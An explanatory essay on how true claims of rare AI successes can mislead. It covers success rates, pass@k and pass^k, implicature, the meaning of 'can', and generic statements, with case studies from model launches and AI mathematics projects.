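# Rare AI successes in public claims: when a true statement about AI capability is deceptive

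## What a true but rare capability claim is

A capability claim is a public statement that an AI system can do, or has done, some task. Companies make such claims when they launch a model, and reporters, investors and critics pass them on. Many are true but rest on a rare success, meaning one that is real but makes up a small share of the attempts, tasks or settings that people might take it to represent. Philosophers and courts argued about true statements that leave false impressions long before anyone made one about AI, and much of what they worked out applies to AI capability claims.

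In an invented example, a company announces that its model repaired, without help, a software fault that engineers had failed to fix for years. The claim is true, since the fault was real, the repair works, and nobody helped the model. But the company's logs record 100 attempts by the model, 98 of which failed, and the announcement doesn't mention the failures.

The denominator is the total number of attempts or tasks, including failures, here 100. The success rate is the 2 successes divided by 100, or 2%, and it holds only for the fault, model version, instructions and amount of computing time used in those attempts. A base rate is how common something is in a whole population of cases, before anyone selects from them, so it depends on the population. Among the company's 100 attempts, the base rate of success is also 2%. Someone who opens one of the logs at random has a 98% chance of finding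 a failure, but the press office chose a log that shows a success. The share of all old, stubborn software faults that this model can repair is a different base rate, and the 100 attempts give almost no information about it because they all concern one fault.

The nearest real case is a bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that lets an attacker crash the machine remotely. The flaw was found in a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total. The successful run cost under $50, but they pointed out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight. Their method points each run at a different file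 of the code, so most of the thousand runs were not attempts at that bug, and the runs also produced several dozen other findings. The success rate is therefore not simply one in a thousand, and calculating one requires first deciding what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success.

### Four senses of "rare"

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) reduces claims about AI in mathematics to a template: some tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks with some success rate. Tao complains that announcements often don't specify what each "some" stands for and leave out failures. A success can be rare with respect to any "some" in the template.

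The company's 2 in 100 is a success rate across repeated attempts at one task. Results can vary between attempts because language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random from the likely continuations, and an agent (a model that works through many steps with software tools) can go wrong at any step. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats this randomness as inherent in such agents, so a rerun may change the outcome, the route and the cost. Researchers therefore use both pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. The two are equal for one attempt but diverge quickly as k increases. At a steady 2% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, while the chance of succeeding twice in a row is 1 in 2,500.

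Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time on 507 business tasks such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, with 20 attempts at each. Programs checked the records that the agent left behind, so an attempt failed if the agent sent a polite message but left the database unchanged. The model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.70% of single attempts. It completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries, and 10.93% of them every time. An advertiser could truthfully say that the model can do nearly nine in ten of these tasks, even though it does only about one in nine dependably. The gap was narrower for Claude Opus 5, which succeeded on 66.50% of single attempts and completed 47.53% of the tasks all 20 times.

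A success may instead be rare across tasks. The company's model might repair this one fault nearly every time and fail on every other old fault in the code. To find that out, someone has to record the results on a whole list of tasks, including the dull ones. Tao and three colleagues did so in 2025 with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs and improves them by trial. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, they tried it on 67 mathematical problems, and it slightly improved on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36, and fell short in the other 8.

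An AI system's success rate depends as much on the list of problems as on the system. In January 2026 The Decoder reported on a database of AI attempts at problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The success rate was one to two percent, and the successes were clustered among the easier problems. The third batch of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set AI systems research problems that they have solved but not published, followed nine months later. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) records that the five systems solved 9, 7, 4, 3 and 0 of the ten problems. Models improved a great deal in those months, but the two sets of results can't measure by how much. Nobody knows in advance how long the proof of an open Erdős problem will be, whereas every First Proof problem in that batch had a known solution of at most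 twelve pages. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling even First Proof's second and third batches into one success rate, since both the problems and the scoring changed.

A true claim can also mislead by combining the results of several systems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on ten problems. For seven of them, at least one system produced a passing solution. "AI solved seven of ten" is a fair summary of that result, but it doesn't mean that any single system solved seven. ProofCouncil, a program that coordinates many calls to publicly available models, solved six.

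Results also depend on settings, which include the prompt, the tools and the amount of human help. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes, from TechCrunch's reporting, a benchmark that ran the same models in different software environments on everyday chores with emails, calendars and receipts. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one environment and 38.1% in another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the first and lost to it in the second, so either could be called "the best agent for everyday chores", depending on the environment.

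Human help is probably the setting that readers of announcements find hardest to see. By early 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, Scientific American reported. Most of that help was literature search, and many of the new solutions grew out of dialogue with mathematicians. In at least two cases a model constructed an original, valid proof with little human input, so solutions by AI nearly alone were rare even though solutions with AI help were common. The word "unaided" in the company's announcement places its claim in the rare group, but it leaves open whether an automatic test picked out the 2 good repairs or an engineer read through 100 patches to find them, which is much more work. When OpenAI published its answers to the first First Proof batch, it disclosed that some were "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment".

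A success can also be rare because it requires a large budget. *ProofCouncil* (2026) compares results on nine problems from the second First Proof batch. A single query per problem to GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $12 a problem and solved four, while the ProofCouncil program cost about $350 a problem and solved six. In the third batch, ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and produced nine correct answers, while GPT-6 Astra, called once per problem, cost $36 and produced seven. The underlying models and tools differed, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of spending more. They do show that a success out of reach at one budget may be ordinary at another, and that the budget needed to make it ordinary can fall quickly.

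### Rare in one sense, common in another

A success can be rare in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose the company can run cheap attempts overnight, a test reliably recognises a good repair, and the model has the same 2% chance per attempt of repairing each of the company's other old faults. Making 100 attempts per fault would then clear about 87% of them. Success would be rare per attempt but common per task, and a maintenance team with a good test suite would care mainly about the per-task rate.

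Conversely, a feat can be common across attempts but rare across bugs, as in Anthropic's test of whether Mythos Preview could turn known bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Anthropic described the results in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests. The model succeeded in most trials, but nearly every success relied on the same two bugs. When the testers removed those two, the share of trials with a complete attack fell from nearly three quarters to under a twentieth, according to the figures that *Firefox 147* transcribes from the card's charts.

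A model's success rate on a task can change quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model captured the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. The failed attempts also made progress, as the model averaged 22 steps across all ten. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in May, about a month after the launch. The claim "Mythos can capture the network" was true both times, but the model succeeded in a minority of attempts at first and a majority in May.

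### Lies, mistakes and misleading truths

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of a lie is a statement that the speaker does not believe and makes so that someone else will believe it. An honest mistake is a false statement by someone who believes it. A misleading truth is a true statement that leads its audience to a false belief, whether or not the speaker meant it to. Deception is causing a false belief in a way the speaker is responsible for, and philosophers disagree about whether that requires intent.

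Every word of the company's announcement is true, and the company knows it, so the announcement is neither a lie nor an honest mistake. It would have been a lie if the company had read its logs and then said that the model repairs this fault nine times in ten. It would have been an honest mistake if a clerk had misread the logs and written 20 successes instead of 2. The announcement is a misleading truth if readers conclude from it that they can hand the model an old fault and expect a repair. If the company chose its words to produce that conclusion, it paltered. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression, and distinguishes it from lying by omission, which is passively holding back relevant information.

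Whether a true statement misleads depends partly on its audience. Readers who assume that every press release shows the best of many attempts may not form a false belief. Deceiving people, like misleading them but unlike lying to them, requires that they come to believe something false, so a company that tries to fool its readers and fails has not deceived them.

### Who hears the claim

Buyers decide whether to use the system and how closely to supervise it. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents, describes the common mistake of declaring an agent ready after one successful run. In its example, an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, and it calculates a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row are all well served. That figure is too low because it is the chance that eight trials drawn from those ten, without repeats, are all successes. For an agent that really does succeed 80% of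 the time, the chance is 0.8⁸, about 17%. Even 17% would worry anyone who runs a help desk, and a buyer of the company's model, which succeeds 2% of the time, could not leave it unsupervised for a single job.

Investors decide whether to invest and at what price. They are betting on later versions, so a 2% success rate may interest them more than it interests a buyer, particularly if the previous model's rate was zero. Officials decide on rules, restrictions and spending on defence. A low rate can alarm them, because an attacker who can try 100 times needs only one success. The AI Security Institute concluded from its 3 in 10 result that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. The institute said it could not be sure about well-defended networks, because its simulation had no active defenders. It advised organisations to keep up with security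 updates and access controls.

Even researchers deciding which methods to build on and which results to try to reproduce may not know how many runs a success rate is based on. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many papers on agents report only the single-attempt success rate, too often from one run, and too rarely state the number of runs.

The public's decisions are more diffuse, such as what to learn, whom to vote for, and how much to trust or fear AI. Much of the information that reaches the public is anecdotal. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the Mythos launch as "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes", including one about the 27-year-old bug. Alarming stories about AI behaviour raise the same problem. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on whether AI systems scheme against their users, warns that people can cherry-pick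 anecdotes to give a misleading impression of what a model tends to do, and recommends that researchers report how often they saw the behaviour.

### Two questions

Any of these hearers can ask whether the company's announcement was deceptive and what they should believe about the model. The first question is about the company's conduct: what it knew, what it meant or should have foreseen, and what it owed its audience. The second is about how much evidence one success provides about the model, given how the news reached them.

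The answers can differ in either direction. Suppose the spokeswoman who wrote the announcement never saw the logs. An engineer sent her the working repair, and she described it accurately and in good faith. She may well be blameless. But the engineer shared 2 attempts and withheld 98, and a reader who expects a repair every time is as wrong as if she had intended to mislead.

Suppose the company knew about the 98 and hoped nobody would ask. Its conduct looks worse, but the repair still happened, and it may be informative if no earlier model could do it even once. Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor that Anthropic compared with Mythos Preview, had turned the Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues published the number of attempts along with the successes. If someone had announced only the two successes, a sceptic could have reasonably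 complained that the announcement gave a misleading impression. But a sceptic who also concluded that the two successes meant nothing would have been poorly prepared for Mythos Preview, which produced working attacks 181 times when the team reran the experiment.

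## What "AI can do this" says and what people take it to mean

Someone who reads that a model repaired a fault that engineers had failed to fix for years will usually conclude that the model is good at repairing faults, though the announcement doesn't say so. In *Logic and Conversation*, a 1967 lecture published in 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice explained how hearers make such inferences. He used the term "implicature" for what a hearer is entitled to infer from a statement beyond what its words say.

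### From one success to "it normally works"

Grice's cooperative principle holds that people who talk to each other expect each contribution to serve the purpose of the conversation. He spelled this out in maxims. Under the maxim of quality, speakers don't say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for. Under the maxim of quantity, they give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. Under the maxim of relation, they say what is relevant. Hearers assume the speaker is following the maxims and interpret the words accordingly.

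*Truthfully Misleading* (2021), an article on deceiving people with true sentences, gives a standard example. A asks whether Peter has finished his homework, and B replies that he has done some exercises. That is true even if Peter has done all of them. But "all" would have been more informative and just as short, so A concludes that either Peter hasn't finished or B doesn't know whether he has.

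The same kind of reasoning leads from the company's announcement to a belief about its model:

1. The words commit the company to one event, a working repair that the model made without help. They are equally true whether 2 of 100 attempts succeeded or all 100 did.
2. Readers assume that the event is relevant to them. Hardly any of them care about this particular fault, so the event must matter as a sign of what the model does on other occasions.
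3. If the model failed 98% of the time, that would be about the most useful thing the company could add, and it would take half a line.
4. The company ran the model, so readers take it to know how the attempts went.
5. A company that was giving readers the information they needed would have mentioned such a failure rate. It didn't, so readers conclude that there was no such rate and that the model normally succeeds.

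The homework example seems to point the other way. If the model had succeeded 100 times out of 100, the company would surely have reported that, so its silence is also a reason to think the rate isn't perfect. Both inferences are sound on Grice's account, and they compare the announcement with different things the company might have said. A reader who draws both should conclude that the rate is middling, too high to need a warning but not high enough to advertise. Another reader might suppose that the company tried only once and had no rate to report. Both readers would be wrong, because the company had measured a rate of 2%.

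The fifth step also assumes that the company is cooperating, which is doubtful in advertising. Readers who don't expect a company to volunteer bad news have no reason to infer anything from its silence. The company can also defend itself by citing the other half of the maxim of quantity, which is not to say more than people need. Specialists already know that developers run a model many times and show the best result, so telling them may be unnecessary. But this defence works only if the audience knows about the practice, and most newspaper readers don't.

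A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, but can't cancel part of a sentence's literal meaning. "Our model repaired the fault, once in fifty tries" is coherent, just as B could have said that Peter had done some exercises, and even all of them. "Our model repaired the fault, which is still broken" is not coherent, because "repaired" means that the repair worked. That the model normally succeeds is therefore only an implicature of "Our model repaired the fault". A vaguer phrase cancels it only partly. From "In one of our runs, the model repaired the fault", the reader learns that there were other runs, but not whether there were two or two thousand.

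Since the implicature is cancellable, the company can later deny having meant it, though how much that denial should count is disputed. Leth (2022), in *Lying and Misleading in Context*, discusses a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes asks Inspector Lestrade whether he is armed, and Lestrade replies that he always has something in his hip pocket. Lestrade could have added "namely a beetle" without contradicting himself. But if he had only a beetle, Holmes could still justifiably complain, because he had asked about a weapon and was entitled to take the reply as an answer. Leth concludes that speakers are answerable for what hearers reasonably take them to convey, whatever they privately intended. Otherwise nobody could hold a speaker to anything, since even who "she" refers to and whether a remark is serious depend on what hearers assume. Whether misleading people this way is as bad as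 lying to them is a separate dispute.

### One bullseye and the meaning of "can"

Many announcements use "can" instead of the past tense, as in "our model can repair faults that defeat engineers". In its weak sense, "can" means that something is possible. In its stronger sense, it means that someone or something has the ability to do it. The philosopher Anthony Kenny distinguished the two in the 1970s with the example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime and couldn't do it again. The throw proves that hitting the bullseye was possible for him, but not that he has the ability to do it.

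In a related example, Kenny pointed out that anyone can draw a card that is either red or black from a pack on request, but nobody drawing blind has the ability to draw a red one on request. Claims about AI and open problems often have this structure. If a model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems, and its results are independent, it will probably solve at least one, but nobody could name a particular problem beforehand and expect the model to solve it.

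The model repaired the fault, so it can do so in the sense that the repair is possible, but that sense is too weak to be what anyone wants from a capability claim. A program that ignores its instructions and picks its tokens (the word fragments in which language models write) at random has some chance of producing any possible text, including the repair and a proof of any provable theorem. If possibility were enough, this program could do nearly everything.

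The darts player is a poor comparison for the company's case because luck doesn't explain the model's two successes in 100 attempts. Suppose a repair is 100 tokens long and the program chooses each token at random from 50,000. It would produce that exact text about once in 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts. Even if a great many different repairs would work, random choice wouldn't succeed 2 times in 100, so something about the model explains the successes. But the count alone doesn't show whether a low success rate comes from having no skill or from having some skill at a very hard task, as with a good baseball batter who gets a hit three times in ten.

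The philosophers Matthew Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and David Boylan tried to define the stronger sense in *Agentive Modals* (2017). They proposed, roughly, that people can do a thing if trying some action available to them would result in their doing it. Running the company's model once doesn't meet this condition, because it would probably fail to repair the fault. Running it 300 times and testing every result comes very close, because the chance of at least one success is 99.8%. On this account, "we can repair the fault with our model" may be true of a company with a large computing budget and a good test, but false of a customer who pays for one run.

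Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan also distinguish a general ability from the ability to do something on a particular occasion. A good darts player can hit the bullseye in general, but she may not be able to hit it with this dart. A present-tense capability claim is nearly always about general ability, while a customer with one urgent fault needs the AI to be able to handle that fault.

Philosophers have adapted this approach to language models, which may not try to do anything in the ordinary sense. On one such account, a model has a capability if there are some conditions (a prompt, a set of tools, a way of sampling the output) under which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as being directed at the task. The company's 2% success rate doesn't settle whether the model has the capability. The model was unreliable in those 100 runs, but it might be reliable with a different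 prompt. In that case, it had the capability all along, and the runs used a poor method of drawing it out.

Even a high success rate doesn't prove that a model can work out how to repair a software fault. If someone had posted a patch online and the model had memorised it, 100 successes out of 100 would be evidence of recall. A tester could check for this by altering the fault slightly so that it needs a different repair, and by rewording the bug report, which shouldn't affect the repair. How reliable a model has to be also depends on the task, and one success may be enough for a working attack.

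*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, sorts tasks by the model's probability of solving them. Below a minute threshold, success is practically impossible. Above a much higher one, the model has a stable capability and its successes are more than "lucky guesses". Tasks in between are at the frontier of what the model is learning, and its results on them vary a lot. A task with a 2% success rate belongs in this middle range unless the upper threshold is very low. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar test questions. It warns against diagnosing a weakness from one failed question, because the wording may be ambiguous or the marking faulty. The same caution should apply to inferring a capability from one success.

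The claim "our model can repair this fault" is true if "can" means that a repair is possible, but false if it means that a single run will repair the fault. It is true enough for a buyer who can afford 300 runs and a test. If "can" refers to what the model would do under the best conditions, the claim is undecided. Companies rarely specify which meaning they intend.

### "AI writes working software"

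Some capability claims don't use the word "can". "AI writes working software" is a generic, a sentence that makes a general claim about a category without a word such as "some", "most" or "all". Generics have odd truth conditions. People accept "ducks lay eggs" but reject "ducks are female", although more ducks are female than lay eggs. They also accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although under 1% of mosquitoes do.

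The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie explains this by arguing that generics express the mind's default way of generalising, which develops earlier in childhood than generalising with quantities and takes less effort. On her account, a generic can be true because the property is characteristic of the kind, or because it is striking or dangerous, even if it is uncommon. The default can also interfere with how people judge statements that give explicit quantities. In *Do Ducks Lay Eggs?*, Khemlani, Leslie and colleagues found that people often judged even "all ducks lay eggs" to be true, though less often than "ducks lay eggs".

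If a generic can be true of a small minority, a hearer can't infer a success rate from its truth. People seem to infer one anyway. *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications* (Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman, 2010) tested this with invented animals, which nobody could already know about. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. One group read sentences such as "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches have them. The other group learned the percentage (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90) and judged whether the same sentence was true.

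The first group's estimates averaged about 95%. In the second group, the percentages at which people answered "true" averaged about 70%, and some people accepted the generic at 10%. With "most lorches" instead of "lorches", the gap disappeared and both averages were a little under 80%. Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015) found in *Children's Developing Intuitions About the Truth Conditions and Implications of Novel Generics* that even preschool children read new generics as applying to almost the whole category.

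Cella and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger sample and a 100% level and found the gap again. They also extended it to invented groups of people. Without a generic, participants expected people to vary more than animals do, yet a generic led them to equally sweeping conclusions about both. Knowing how much AI products differ may therefore not lead readers to discount "AI writes working software", although nobody in these experiments was judging software.

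Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal raise a serious objection to this finding in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations*. They point out that the scoring inflates the second group's figure. Anyone who correctly accepted "at least one lorch has purple feathers" at all five levels would score 50%, although a single lorch is enough to make it true. So they asked people directly for the minimum percentage that would make each sentence true. A gap of about ten points then also appeared for "most", "some", "usually" and "typically". For plain generics, the gap was too small to be statistically significant, because people now named a high minimum. It was significant for generics about dangerous properties, such as "Lorches have deadly red feathers".

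So whether people accept generics on weak evidence depends partly on how they are asked, but they drew strong conclusions from generics under both methods. Reuter and colleagues also found that people read a plain generic as covering a larger share than the same sentence with "most", "usually" or "typically". If that carries over from lorches to language models, readers take "AI writes working software" as a stronger claim than "AI usually writes working software", though the first looks more modest.

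Leslie's point about danger applies to sentences such as "AI breaks into company networks". *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* supports it with an evolutionary argument that failing to avoid a harmful kind of thing is worse than avoiding a harmless one. In three experiments reported in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) found that danger made people more willing to endorse a generic, but the effect may be modest and is probably smaller than earlier work had suggested.

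The closest evidence on press releases comes from science news. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine. These were written as generics ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". On a five-point scale of how widely the finding applied, the past tense lowered ratings by about a third of a point. It also made the findings very slightly more credible, so writing "the model repaired a fault" instead of "the model repairs faults" would not reduce trust in a press release.

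Laypeople rated the generics as broader and more credible than most scientists did, and two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, rated them higher still. Peters and colleagues note earlier findings that language models often replace qualified claims with generics when they summarise scientific texts. Even if a company worded its announcement carefully, a chatbot's summary could leave out the qualifications.

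### From one good answer to the next

Even a reader who pays close attention to the wording will bring assumptions about what else the system can do. In a 2017 essay on mistaken predictions about AI, the roboticist Rodney Brooks distinguished performance, meaning what a system did on a task, from competence, the wider understanding that people infer from it. If a person says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, anyone would assume they also know what shape a Frisbee is and whether it is good to eat. An image-labelling program of that time could produce the same caption but could not answer questions about either.

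In linguistics, Noam Chomsky used the terms "performance" and "competence" to make a different point, that slips in performance don't show a lack of competence. A fluent speaker who is tired, for example, may garble a sentence. Readers of AI news need this caution about inferring too much from a failure as well as Brooks's warning about inferring too much from a success.

A version of Brooks's problem arises with more recent models. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites 2025 work by Mancoridis and colleagues on "potemkin understanding", in which a model may correctly define a concept such as metaphor but then fail to tell which of several texts contain one. A person who could give the definition would find the sorting easy, so asking for a definition is a good test for people but a poor one for the model.

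Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants in an online survey first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgments, on questions from 79 standard test tasks including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

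For most pairs of questions drawn at random, people didn't revise their estimate. They revised it when the questions seemed related, and a small language model trained on the survey could predict these revisions. According to that model, people are more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer (a probability of 0.46) than after a right one (0.32). One reported failure may therefore change more readers' minds than one reported success, so critics of hype should consider reports of failure too.

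But the models' strengths didn't follow the pattern people expected. Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, correctly worked out a quantity in economics but got a plain arithmetic problem wrong. It also kept track of which footballer was in which position but failed on an almost identical question. In both cases, participants who saw the correct answer had become more confident that the model would get the other question right.

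Vafa and colleagues show with a made-up example how this can make a more capable model less useful. One model can do arithmetic and nothing else. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who sees the second model do multivariable calculus may trust it with all of mathematics, and will then get more wrong answers than a user who gives the first model only arithmetic.

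They then used a predictor trained to simulate people's beliefs to estimate how well those beliefs would match the answers of eight real models. When right and wrong answers mattered equally, GPT-4 matched best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. For a cautious user who would rely on a model only when 99% sure, GPT-4 came last at 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca 7B came first at 0.392. The margin is small, and the models are now very old. The result is decent evidence that greater ability doesn't automatically make a model easier to judge, but only weak evidence that it makes a model harder to judge.

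Related experiments point to the same source for the error. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people predicted other people's choices much better than they predicted an AI model's, and describes a 2024 study by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people projected human ideas of difficulty onto a language model. None of these experiments showed participants a success chosen for publicity. A real announcement concerns a feat that is very hard for people, and among people, someone who can do the hard thing can certainly do the easy ones. In the company's case, readers would therefore expect the model to handle simpler faults easily, but they couldn't confirm that from the logs.

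### Filling in the blanks

Tao's template can help separate what a particular claim says from what people take it to mean. Each "some" in the template is a blank to fill in, and the full version also has blanks for the field of the work and for its correctness and quality. Tao calls a version weak or strong depending on how the blanks are filled. A rare success establishes a weak version, in which some tool did some task at some cost, but an audience that hears only about the success may come away believing a strong one.

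The procedure is to write out the template, enter what the speaker actually said, and mark each place that the speaker left empty. Then comes the step that takes judgment, which is to enter what this particular audience will probably supply for itself. For the company's announcement, with general readers as the audience, the result looks like this:

| Place in the template | What the company said | What readers will probably supply | What the logs support |
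|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | "Our model" | The version on sale, used in the ordinary way | One version, with the instructions and computing time of those runs |
| Task | One old fault | Old, stubborn faults in general, and easier ones too | One old fault |
| Cost | Nothing | The price of one run | 100 runs, plus the work of checking them |
| Supervision | "Without help" | Nobody had to do anything | No help during the repair, and no information on who found the 2 good patches |
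| Success rate | Nothing | It normally works | 2 in 100 |
| Quality | The repair works | Engineers could install it as it is | Both patches repair the fault, and nobody recorded whether they are tidy or easy to maintain |

An omitted detail is harmless if readers fill it in correctly, or if their error wouldn't affect anything they do. For a buyer, the worst omission here is the success rate, because they would expect a repair and get one in only 2% of runs. An investor may care more about the task, because a model that can repair only this fault has no market. A software engineer might fill in the supervision row correctly, assuming from experience that someone had to sort good patches from bad. The table therefore has to be redone for each audience. People will disagree about the third column, and they can resolve this by asking some readers what they took the announcement to mean.

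Tao notes that announcements also often leave out how far the problem overlapped with earlier published work. In the company's case, someone may already have posted a fix for the fault, or something close to it. A reader can sometimes check this with a search, but the success rate is much harder to find out from outside, because only the company knows how many times it ran the model.

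## Finding the number of attempts behind a success

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At the invented company's 2% success rate, 35 attempts give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success, and 149 give a 95% chance. Anyone who makes enough attempts will almost certainly have a success to announce.

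A reader who hears only about a success can't work out the model's success rate, because models with very different rates could lead to the same press release. A model that succeeds 87% of the time has an 87% chance of producing a success in one attempt. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has about the same chance of producing at least one success in 100 attempts, as does a model that succeeds 0.2% of the time in 1,000 attempts.

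### Estimating pass@k and pass^k from a log

Suppose a log records n attempts, of which c succeeded. The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to put c/n in place of p. On average this comes out too low, because pass@k rises more and more slowly as p grows. A log with a few successes too many raises the estimate by less than a log with a few too few lowers it. Researchers therefore usually use another formula, which OpenAI popularised in 2021 when it tested its Codex programming model:

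pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible selections of k attempts from the log that contain only failures.

For the company's 2 successes in 100 attempts, the formula gives 19% for k = 10 and 75% for k = 50. The obvious method gives 18% and 64%. For k = 100 the formula gives 100%, but only because the log contains a success. An estimate is of little use unless n is well above k.

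Pass^k is pᵏ, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance of completing eight jobs in a row. The estimate from a log of n trials with c successes is C(c, k) / C(n, k), which is also unreliable when k is close to n. *AgentWorld*'s misleading 2.2% comes from using this estimate with k = 8 and only 10 trials.

Pass@k is the right measure only if there is a way to tell which attempt succeeded. A computer can check a hundred attempted proofs overnight and keep the valid one, but a patient with ten conflicting diagnoses from a chatbot isn't helped by one of them being correct if they can't tell which.

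All these formulas apply to a single task. On a list of tasks, some are easy for the model and others hopeless, so repeating the whole list adds fewer new successes than the formulas suggest. The research organisation Epoch AI found this with FrontierMath, its collection of unpublished mathematics problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, solved 6 of 48 problems in each of two runs. If its chance had been one in eight on every problem, it would on average have solved about 11 different problems across the two runs, with less than one solved both times. It actually solved 8, including four in both runs.

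Repeated attempts help only with tasks that a model sometimes manages. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that Epoch AI did 32 runs with a version of GPT-5, and the share of problems solved at least once appeared to level off below 50%. Counting every problem that any model had solved on any run raised the share to 57%. Those models are old now, but the pattern matters for any claim that a model will succeed if it is allowed to try again.

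### Where the attempts go missing

The number of attempts, k, can go unreported even when nobody is trying to hide it. In a January post, Tao (2026) described the reluctance to disclose negative results as one of the biggest statistical biases in judging the true success rate of AI tools. People who apply a tool to an open problem and get nowhere have little incentive to report it, and if they do, their posts are less likely to go viral. Selection therefore happens twice, once when people decide what to publish and again when others decide what to share.

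An announcement can leave out whole problems that the model tried and failed to solve. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had produced ten results on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The company said each result cost under $2,000. Willison (2026) remarked that there was no information on how many problems OpenAI had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. In a comment quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success, but he didn't say how many.

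The average cost of a solution depends on the number of attempts. If OpenAI tried 20 problems at $2,000 each to get its ten solutions, each solution cost $4,000 on average. If it tried 200, each cost $40,000. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* compared the announcement to a lottery winner who mentions the price of the winning ticket but not the price of the others. The expert rightly added that the proofs have the same mathematical value however many attempts failed.

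OpenAI disclosed more in October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said that the company was also publishing statistics on the number of problems attempted, and that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The model worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

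Dividing the 722 manuscripts by the 4,000 problems gives 18%, but this may count the same result more than once. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results, and that a family can contain companion arguments or alternative proofs of the same thing. Dividing the families by 4,000 gives 9%. Neither figure is the success rate, since OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. A correct but insignificant solution could be missing from the numerator while its problem still counts in the denominator. Still, the figure of 4,000 rules out the possibility that the model solves nearly every problem it tries and OpenAI published all the solutions.

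The number of attempts on a single problem is harder to find, because even the people involved may not have kept count. For First Proof's first batch in February 2026, OpenAI selected some of its answers from several attempts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes further selection. The company ran the problems on a model still in training. An early version solved two, and OpenAI estimated that later versions solved at least three more. Staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful. For some attempts, they asked the model to expand or clarify parts of a proof after experts had commented on it.

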